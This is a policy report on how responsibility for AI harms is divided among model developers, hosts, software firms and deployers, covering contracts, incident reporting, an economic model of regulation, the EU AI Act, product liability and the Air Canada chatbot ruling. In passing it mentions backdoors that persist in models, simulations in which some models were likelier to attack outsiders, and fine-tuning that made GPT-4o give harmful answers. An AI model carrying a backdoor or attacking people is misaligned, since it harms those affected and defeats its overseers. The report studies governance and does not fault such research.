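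A *notice clause* requires the supplier to announce changes in advance. Each customer needs time to test the new version, and these periods add up along the chain. If the host, the software firm and the employer each need 30 days to test a new model before passing it on or using it, the developer has to give 90 days' notice. If it gives only 30, the host may use them all and leave the others no time to test. Notice also helps little if the customer can't do anything about the change, so the employer should ask for the right to stay on the old version for a time, or to leave without a penalty if the new one fails its tests. Amazon's 2024 promise to customers of its Titan models covered part of this.

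Small customers may not get such terms. Schnurr expects some suppliers to offer help with compliance to win customers. He also warns that differences in power and knowledge can prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when an incident makes it most necessary. He recommends that contracts state in advance what happens if a supplier cannot or will not provide information. For instance, the employer's contract could let an independent tester examine the product or let the employer suspend payment.

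### Reports that travel back to the developer

Suppliers also need information from their customers. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency for technology policy, recommends that developers tell deployers about a system's intended uses, and that deployers tell developers about its actual effects so that developers can adjust it.

Without such reports, a fault that is common overall can look like bad luck to each customer. Suppose a model invents a qualification once in every 20,000 applications, and each of 200 software firms processes 10,000 applications a month. Each firm would see the fault about once every two months and might treat it as a one-off, but it would happen about 100 times a month across all the firms. Even if the firms reported only one case in ten, the developer would receive about ten reports a month and could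 recognise a pattern.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, investigate them and correct the problem. Schnurr points out that the article does not require suppliers to help with the investigation. Any duty to help has to come from the written agreements under Article 25(4). If lawmakers adopted his proposal, those agreements would exclude a model developer without a direct contract. An error in one résumé would probably not count as a serious incident, so developers would hear about most ordinary faults only if customers chose to report them.

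Schnurr recommends that suppliers also warn their customers about incidents in other systems that use the same component. If one software firm reported the invented qualifications, the developer could alert the other 199. He also suggests an industry-wide database, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity, because existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users. Such a database would need a standard format, protection for trade secrets, and details of the component at fault. A report that named only the hiring product would not help another firm that used the same model.

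A developer also needs evidence to investigate a report. Providers of high-risk systems must keep the system's automatic logs, but only those under their control. A firm that uses a model through an interface typically has no access to the supplier's logs. Schnurr proposes that suppliers disclose whether they keep such logs and share the relevant ones when a provider suspects a risk. In the hiring example, the software firm would need to arrange this with the cloud host in advance, because the host might delete its logs long before the warehouse supervisor asked about her score.

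## Principles and frameworks for dividing responsibility

Better information would help the companies in the hiring example see a risk, but it would not settle which of them has to deal with it. Researchers, regulators and industry groups have proposed several ways to decide who should. Many of these depend on how much a developer can do to make a model safe before anyone has chosen a use for it.

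### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying the setting. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention a close deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, and the model writes the email without any information about that page. A developer could stop the model from helping phishers only by stopping it from writing emails, which would also make it useless to honest marketers.

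Disinformation raises a similar difficulty. The essay cites research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

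Their argument is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection, and they make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also made an exception for sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, but would find a similar block on emails hard to justify. The case for putting a safeguard in the model therefore depends on what the model can detect and how much legitimate use the safeguard would block.

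The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, reaches a similar conclusion. O'Keefe accepts many of their points but objects to ruling out any level in advance. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and choosing between them takes skill. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) supports this view. It groups controls by whether they act on the training data, the trained model or the surrounding system, and recommends combining them because each has its own weaknesses.

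The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in safety training. For faults that come from training, O'Keefe's position fits the evidence better. A backdoor remains in the model in every product that uses it, and in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, some models were far more likely than others to attack outsiders. Agents also weaken the argument about missing context, because an agent that can open a link may be able to see what the email is for. But someone can still hide a harmful purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks.

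*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the two approaches from the viewpoint of safety engineering. Engineers traditionally start with a *hazard*, a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. They then trace its possible causes to individual parts and add controls. McDermid and colleagues call this *downstream* safety, and the controls it requires depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can grip a frail resident. In a factory, the most important control might be a way for maintenance staff to disable the robot before they start work.

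They call the tests and safeguards of AI developers *upstream* safety. Developers look for abilities that could be dangerous across many uses, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or evading human control. These tests cannot show whether the robot grips too hard, and a care home cannot test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

Covering every use in advance is difficult even for simple components. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric car motor that manufacturers might fit to each wheel or only to the rear axle. Engineers analysing the motor on its own have to consider every arrangement, which is harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the developer of a single-purpose system often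 works with the organisation that will use it, so both can foresee the likely harms. The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no such partner.

McDermid and colleagues want the two kinds of analysis to inform each other, partly so that the right organisations can take responsibility. In the hiring example, the developer could report that its model rates people with career gaps less favourably, and the software firm could work out how this would affect a ranking of applicants.

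### Four principles and one rejected applicant

A new version of the warehouse supervisor's case shows how common principles of responsibility can conflict. Suppose the model developer discovered before release that the model penalized career gaps but did not publish this, and did not know that anyone used the model for hiring. The software firm could have withheld employment dates from the model but did not know about the penalty. The employer trusted the ranking and read only the top 40 applications. The penalty moved the supervisor from 35th place to 112th, so the recruiter never read her résumé.

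One principle ties responsibility to knowledge and control. According to Reed and colleagues, Fraser and Suzor (2025) argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has both at the same time. If this principle were applied strictly, nobody would be responsible for the supervisor's rejection. The developer knew about the weakness but not about the use. The software firm controlled the dates and the employer controlled the cut-off, but neither knew that anything was wrong.

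The principle can also reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its AI closely collects evidence a regulator can use against it, while one that barely monitors can plausibly claim not to have known.

Fraser and Suzor partly address this problem by treating an AI hazard as a set of conditions, including the product's design, its setting and the organisation around it, instead of looking for the technical cause of one bad output. Henry Fraser applies this idea to companion chatbots in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*. Nobody can predict everything a chatbot will write, but a provider can foresee harm if it markets the chatbot to people with mental illness, makes it available to children and lets users choose abusive characters. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly rejects the defence that a harm was unforeseeable because an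 AI agent caused it in a novel way.

By this reasoning, the software firm should have considered career gaps when it decided to send employment dates to a model that rates people, because it could have seen that risk without the developer's finding. The principle therefore covers what a company should have found out as well as what it knew, though someone still has to decide how much investigation to expect from a small firm.

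Economists often assign responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws this principle from Steven Shavell's work on accident law. Suppose retraining the model would cost the developer €2 million, while removing the dates and retesting the product would cost the software firm €5,000. The employer could instead read the other 260 applications, which would cost €520 at three minutes each and €40 an hour. For this one vacancy, the employer can prevent the harm most cheaply. But if the software firm has 100 such customers, each with 50 vacancies a year, the extra reading would cost €2.6 million a year, so the software firm could prevent the harm much more cheaply.

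These figures leave out what each company knows. The software firm would not spend €5,000 on a problem it had never heard of, and the developer could have told it about the problem by email. If the software firm had to pay for all the harm, the developer would have little reason to send that email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the cost will tend to do too little. The developer should therefore have some responsibility for giving a warning, even if only the software firm can act on it cheaply.

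The principle needs another limit. The supervisor could easily have disguised her career gap if she had known about the penalty, but few people would conclude that she was responsible for her rejection.

Others assign responsibility to whoever profits or can afford to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, although they see no legal means of enforcing this. The principle would help the supervisor if the software firm went bankrupt. It is less useful for preventing harm, because a software firm that never paid for harm would have no financial reason to remove the dates. A developer may also earn very little from a particular use. At one cent per résumé, it would take in €3 from this vacancy. A developer that gave its model away would take in nothing, however much it knew about the weakness.

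Responsibility could also stay with whoever chose the use. The employer decided to rank applicants with software and to stop at 40, and it is the only company the supervisor can identify. Reed and colleagues consider the argument that an AI is simply the mechanism an organisation has chosen for a task, like a machine or a human agent. They reply that the law does not hold people responsible for every failure of a machine or an agent, but also considers which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. Nobody told this employer about the penalty, but testing résumés with and without a gap could have revealed it, so the employer's ignorance is only a partial excuse.

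An organisation may also choose a use of AI but control little of it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* argues that tools such as résumé screeners move power from individual decision-makers to model developers and data engineers. The employer in the example kept the important power to choose the cut-off, but applied it to a ranking that others had designed. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentioned earlier, recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own use cases and leave systemic risks to others. This limit is reasonable because the employer can check whom it rejects but can do little about a weakness that affects thousands of products.

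The principles conflict less if they govern different duties. The software firm can prevent the harm most cheaply across all its customers, so it should have to test for unfair penalties and remove the dates. The developer has a duty to warn because of what it knows. The employer should answer the supervisor's questions and check some of its rejections, because it chose how to use the system. Ability to pay matters mainly when the company that caused the harm cannot compensate her.

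### When a weak safety rule makes a product less safe

Legislators also have to decide which companies a safety rule should bind. If most risks depend on how AI is used, that seems like a reason to regulate finished products. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) supports rules for high-risk applications and warns that some other safety rules could concentrate power. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a rule that binds only the companies building products could make those products less safe.

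Their economic model has two players, a developer of general-purpose AI and a "domain specialist", which corresponds to the system builder in the hiring example. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to provide, or withdraws.
4. The builder decides how much to add, or withdraws.

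If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's safety, while the cost of safety work rises with its square. Let *D* be the level of safety the developer provides, *F* the final level and *s* the developer's share of the revenue. With the numbers in the paper's main example, the profits are:

developer's profit = *s* × *F* − *D*²

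builder's profit = (1 − *s*) × *F* − (*F* − *D*)²

Suppose the developer and the builder share the revenue equally. Without any rule, each contributes 0.25 to safety, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Now the regulator requires the builder to reach 0.49, slightly less than the product achieved before. The developer can contribute nothing and leave all the work to the builder. The builder still complies because it earns about 0.005, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum. Safety falls to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245.

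Applying the same formulas to other minimums, again with an equal split, gives these results:

| Minimum for the builder | Developer's contribution | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A very low minimum has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue if it let safety fall that far. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the builder has to give up nearly all its profit. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by almost a quarter near the bottom of that range.

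Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level will backfire. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the builder gets a larger share. They also simulate a case with three builders, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. In that simulation, a minimum for the builders alone made two of the three products less safe, and adding a minimum for the developer avoided this.

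Rules for both companies can leave both better off. In the simple example, if the developer must provide 0.5 and the builder must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not do this without a rule, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the extra revenue. The rule enforces a bargain that they would both like but cannot trust each other to keep. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

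The proof depends on the simplifying assumptions that both companies know each other's costs and obey the rule, and that the builder can replace any safety work the developer leaves out. The last assumption is plausible for filters, but a software firm cannot remove a backdoor it cannot find, however much it spends. In the model, the developer loses revenue when safety falls but never has to compensate anyone, so the model does not show whether liability would prevent the problem. It also includes no data from real companies, so it cannot show how often such rules backfire. It does give legislators a good reason to ask how a rule for builders would change what developers do.

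### One accountable party for each activity

CoSAI's May 2026 framework tries to set out how several companies should divide the work, which a minimum standard does not do. It sorts an AI product into five layers and requires exactly one accountable party for each activity within them.

| Layer | Examples of activities | Accountable party in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Industry rules, usage policies | Employer |
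| Information | Data classification, encryption | Employer or software firm, depending on the activity |
| Application | Product design, safety systems, connections to data | Software firm |
| Platform | Computing and access to the model | Cloud host |
| Model provider | Training data, model tests, version records | Model developer |

CoSAI uses the same layers for every product, but who is accountable for each layer depends on what the customer buys. Agreeing on this in advance should save time in an emergency such as the chatbot leak described earlier, because each party would know which control to check.

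*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for liability. Whoever controls a layer would be liable for its failures. A contract that names a customer as the system's owner would not make the customer responsible for layers it cannot control.

Some of CoSAI's assignments fit this idea badly. Its table for the platform layer makes the model developer accountable for fine-tuning, although the application developer (the software firm in the hiring example) does the work. The model developer may never see the firm's training examples, and the developer of an open model may not know that the firm exists. The firm is usually in a better position to discover whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards. CoSAI's description of platform services, by contrast, leaves decisions about fine-tuning to the customer.

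The rule of one accountable party also gives way when an agent becomes more independent. CoSAI describes six levels of autonomy:

- At levels 0 and 1, a person starts every action, and the user or the user's organisation is accountable for what the agent does.
- At levels 2 and 3, a person approves the agent's plans or supervises its work, and accountability moves to the application developer.
- At levels 4 and 5, the agent works mostly alone, and the application developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the software for running agents.

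Shared accountability may be realistic for such agents, but CoSAI adopted its rule to stop companies from blaming one another. The levels can also shift accountability to a company that did not make the decision. Suppose the employer stops approving the hiring agent's shortlists and lets it reject applicants automatically. The two suppliers would then share accountability for the agent's behaviour, even though the employer removed the human check. CoSAI keeps the employer accountable for setting the agent's limits, so a dispute would probably be about whether a bad rejection was a failure of the limits or of the agent.

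Dividing responsibility into layers may make people feel less responsible. Programmers build large systems from separate modules so that nobody has to understand every part. According to research described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this habit splits up the knowledge that ethical decisions require and leads people to disown problems elsewhere in the supply chain. A software firm might treat the training data as the developer's responsibility and the cut-off as the employer's, and never check how the two combine. Users of CoSAI's framework could avoid this by adding "test the assembled product" to its list of activities and naming one company to do it.

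### Sharing responsibility by contribution

Reed and colleagues start from the harm instead of a list of activities. They think regulators should consider each company's contribution to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and how far it could have prevented the harm. The organisation that uses the AI for a regulated activity, such as a bank, would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would no longer escape scrutiny. Reed and colleagues argue that when several companies contributed to a result, it is incoherent to make one of them responsible for all of it.

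This approach handles combined causes better than CoSAI's rule does. If the developer's model penalised career gaps and the software firm's instructions doubled the penalty, a regulator could hold both companies responsible. Under CoSAI's rule, each company might show that it had completed its own activities, and nobody would be responsible for the combined effect unless someone had assigned responsibility for the final test.

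CoSAI's approach is more useful before harm occurs. "Contribution" and "preventive capacity" are hard to measure, and a company that expects to share the blame may wait for another to act. Reed and colleagues offer no formula for weighing their four factors, so two regulators might treat a developer with much knowledge but little control very differently. The approaches can be combined. Companies could assign each task to one party in advance, and a regulator could examine everyone's contribution if harm occurred anyway. A company that had completed its assigned tasks would have evidence in its favour, but not automatic immunity.

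### The software industry's position

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company". The paper distinguishes developers, integrators and deployers. An integrator builds someone else's model into an application, as the software firm does in the hiring example.

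BSA divides responsibility by what each company can see. Developers and integrators usually cannot see how customers use a product, while deployers often deal directly with the people it affects. BSA therefore considers deployers best placed to check that a use matches the intended one, arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. It compares this division to the one in privacy law between the company that decides why to process personal data and the company that processes it on the first company's instructions.

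Much of this is sensible, and it agrees with Reed and colleagues that duties should reflect knowledge and control. But it treats what each company can see of the chain as largely fixed, even though suppliers choose what to record and disclose, and a law could require them to tell customers more. If legislators based duties only on what each company can see now, a developer could limit its duties by learning less about its customers, and a deployer would have to review outputs without knowing which weaknesses to look for.

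The proposal also favours BSA's members in some respects, since it gives their customers most of the work of checking products in use. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, and that this makes risk management less effective if the users have no practical control. The employer can reasonably review a sample of rejected applications, but it should not have to find a penalty the developer already knows about.

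### What 272 experts thought

The expert study mentioned in the first section, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked who is most responsible for AI risks and who is most vulnerable to them. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

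The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. They scored seven groups from 1 to 5 for responsibility, which combined a duty to act, the ability to act and influence over the harm. They also scored how exposed and sensitive each group was to the risk.

General-purpose developers had a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored just as high for most risks. People affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Users were about as vulnerable as affected people and had at most moderate responsibility. General-purpose developers typically scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, because lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation can hurt them. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing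 power or data, were the least vulnerable group, at 2 for most risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes the same mismatch in aviation and medicines. Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft, so engineers and regulators have to protect them. In both industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible companies reasons to be careful. According to the study, AI has few comparable mechanisms, and competition puts a developer at a disadvantage if it slows down to make its model safer. One participant warned against giving responsibility to affected people, because they lack the power to reduce the risk.

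The scores are good evidence of what this group of specialists expects from developers and governments. They give legislators some reason to be wary of a scheme that leaves most of the work to users. But the participants were not a random sample of experts. Some nominated themselves, which may have attracted people who worry more than average, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which could itself deploy AI, funded the study and reviewed its design. According to the study, the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

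Expert agreement also cannot settle a moral question. The study describes disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, meaning they concern what people ought to do and more data would not resolve them. Its definition of responsibility makes the scores harder to interpret, because it combines three things in one number. A developer might score 5 because it could prevent the harm, ought to prevent it or helped cause it, and each reason could support a different law.

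The ratings also apply to whole categories of risk, not to particular products, so a high score for developers on discrimination does not show that the developer, rather than the software firm, should have removed the supervisor's employment dates. The experts did not rate which safeguards would work, so a legislator who wanted to reduce discrimination in hiring would need other evidence to choose among stricter tests of models, tests of finished products and a requirement that recruiters read more applications.

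## Who the law holds responsible

Legislators and judges have had to divide responsibility before researchers have agreed on a principle. Regulation sets duties in advance, and a regulator can fine a company that neglects them even if nobody has suffered harm. Liability law lets an injured person claim compensation afterwards. A company may follow every regulation and still owe compensation, or break one without owing compensation to anyone.

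| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | System builders and deployers | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
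| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Rules for models

Under the EU AI Act, the developer in the hiring example must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) to train. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must also test for and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

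The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) that about three weeks after that date the Commission asked several developers how they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received such requests. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is too weak.

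The two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are narrower. They put their main duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents. California generally allows 15 days for a report, and New York allows 72 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

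None of these laws would clearly have made the developer in the hiring example reveal that its model penalised career gaps. The state laws are about disasters, not biased scores. The EU's documentation duties come closer to requiring this, but their list of minimum contents does not mention known failures.

### Rules for systems and uses

The EU's rules for an AI system depend on its purpose. CV screening is a high-risk use, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations* explains. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software firm that connects a general-purpose model to a hiring product. That firm is the provider of a high-risk system even if it did not train the model. It must manage the system's risks, document its design, register it and correct faults. It must also assess whether the system complies with the Act. For hiring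 tools, the firm does this assessment itself, so the resulting CE mark does not prove to an employer that an outsider has tested the product.

The employer has its own duties under Article 26. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text, which requires a deployer to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
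- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and report and suspend it if there is reason to think it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

An employer must also tell its workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them.

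Several of these duties would matter to the warehouse supervisor. If the software firm instructed recruiters to read at least the top half of the applications, an employer that read 40 out of 300 would break the first duty. A recruiter who cannot change or override a score may lack the authority that the second duty requires. The employer would have to tell the supervisor that it used the system, but if she waited more than six months to complain, the employer might already have deleted the logs.

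Reed and colleagues describe most of Article 26 as duties of care. The employer must set up monitoring, for example, but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. They regard the duty to suspend a risky system, however, as absolute. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, that duty begins when the deployer has "reason to consider" that following the instructions may create a risk. An employer that tests for a career-gap penalty and finds one may therefore have to stop using the product, while one that never tests may carry on. The duty to monitor limits the advantage of not testing, but the provider's instructions largely determine what the employer has to monitor.

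Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. A municipality that bought the hiring product would have to do this, but the warehouse company would not.

Article 26 will not apply to hiring until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts older, unchanged products, and the exemption covers "operators", which include deployers as well as sellers. An employer that starts using such a product in 2029 may therefore also be exempt from Article 26. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems, but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

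Colorado took a similar approach to the EU's in its 2024 AI law, which gave both developers and deployers duties to protect people from discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In 2025 the state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and legislators continued to argue over its content. Advice based on the 2024 text may therefore be out of date, so an employer with applicants in Colorado needs to check which version applies and from when.

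### How an employer can become a provider

A company that buys a product as a deployer may later become its provider through its own actions. The amended text of Article 25(1), published by the European Commission, lists three ways this can happen.

The first way to become a provider is to put one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system. If the employer offered the screening product to its subsidiaries under its own brand, it would become a provider, although its contract could leave the compliance work to the software firm.

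The second is to make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act defines this as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Adjusting skill weights on a settings page would not normally qualify, since the software firm designed the product to allow it. Adding a second model that judges applicants' personalities from video probably would. Retraining the product on the employer's past hiring decisions is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the firm planned for customers to do so. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

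The third is to use an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, as in the earlier example of the office assistant that ranks applicants. A manager could do this in an afternoon without telling the legal department. The employer would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a product whose design it has never seen, and the original provider might not help.

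Reading only 40 applications would be a poor use of a system that was already high-risk, so the employer would remain a deployer and answer for that use under Article 26.

### When retraining creates a new model provider

A different rule determines whether a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model developer. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, it does if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third as much computing power as the original training as an indication of such a change.

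According to the guidelines, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A firm that retrains all of a model's parameters therefore reaches the threshold when it uses roughly a third as much text as the original developer did. Suppose the developer used 15 trillion *tokens*, the short pieces of text a model processes, and the software firm fine-tunes the model on 100,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each. The firm has used 100 million tokens and would need 50,000 times as many to reach the threshold of about 5 trillion.

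If a firm does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the developer used, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This can put the firm at a disadvantage. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the ordinary threshold is 2 × 10²⁶, but the substitute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, 60 times lower.

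Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below even the substitute threshold, so training the model on past applications would almost certainly not make the software firm or the employer its provider. If the firm fine-tuned the model through the developer's interface, it might not even count as the one who modified it, because the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give harmful answers to unrelated questions by training it on only 6,000 examples, which takes far less compute than the threshold. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased systemic risk, since the compute figure is only an indication. But it says in its FAQ that firms become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not binding, and only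 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

This gap matters less for the hiring product because the software firm is already the provider of a high-risk system. Once the rules for such systems apply, the firm must deal with any damage its fine-tuning does. The gap is wider for a firm that publishes a fine-tuned model for others to build on, or uses one in a product that is not high-risk.

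A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm must also meet the extra duties for such models.

A software firm can also become a model's provider without changing the model. This happens if the developer is outside the EU and has clearly excluded the European market, but the firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway. The firm would then have to give regulators documentation of training it took no part in, so it should check the developer's terms before choosing a model.

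### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* explains that the directive extends strict liability to software. Under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

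Suppose a European hospital uses a sepsis alert built on a general-purpose model. An update to the model makes the alert miss cases, and a patient suffers lasting injury. The patient can claim compensation from the company that built the alert, and also from the model developer if the model was a defective component that made the alert defective. The hospital made neither, so a claim against it would normally depend on national rules about negligence or medical care.

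Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* states that liability falls on the business that deployed an agent, not on the model provider. This is a reasonable guide to broken promises, where the customer has a contract with the deployer, but it is misleading for injuries covered by the directive, which lets the patient claim from a component maker without a contract.

The directive also helps claimants who cannot see how a product works. A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient who shows that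 a defect or a causal link is likely may also benefit from a presumption. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. If the builder never recorded which version of the model was in use when an alert was missed, a disclosure order will not recover that information. The patient also cannot yet rely on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply until 2027 or 2028.

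A builder that compensates the patient may want to recover the money from the developer. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* warns that developers could ask their customers to waive the right to do so as a condition of using the model. The directive's provision on such waivers was meant to protect small software companies that supply components, but large developers may try to get similar terms. The patient would still receive compensation, but a small builder might have to pay for a fault it could not see or fix.

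MLex expects much to depend on how courts interpret "substantial modification" and "manufacturer's control". A developer that updates its model through an interface keeps some control over it, so it may be liable for a defect that appears long after the sale. The developer of an open model that a builder downloaded and retrained would have a better argument that it was not responsible for a defect.

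The warehouse supervisor could not use the directive to claim for a lost job. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. She would have to rely on discrimination law, probably in a claim against the employer.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. Disclosure procedures may differ between countries, and some may miss the deadline. In those that do, the patient could not simply rely on the directive against a private company, because directives do not directly impose obligations on private parties. Products placed on the market before that date stay under the 1985 rules, which were not written with software in mind.

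### What the withdrawn directive leaves open

The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, allowed courts to presume a link between a company's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

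This would have been most useful for harms outside the Product Liability Directive, including those that are a deployer's fault. Suppose a landlord's screening tool wrongly reports that a prospective tenant has unpaid debts, and she loses the flat. Her loss is financial, so she has to prove fault under national law, and the rules of proof vary by country. EU discrimination law eases the burden of proof for claimants, but it won't help her if the error has nothing to do with a protected characteristic.

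Noto La Diega argues that even the proposed directive was inadequate, because claimants would still have had to show fault in systems that behave unpredictably, and that the inherent risks of AI could justify strict liability. The tenant would then not have to investigate how the tool went wrong. But someone would still have to decide whether the landlord, the software firm or the model developer was strictly liable, and that decision would determine which of them had a reason to prevent further errors.

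### Three cases

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a family funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling. Another page on the airline's website said they could not, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

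Moffatt sued Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, not whoever had built it. Air Canada could check the chatbot's answers against its own website, even if it did not know how the chatbot produced them. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so not knowing about the wrong answer was no defence. Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling.

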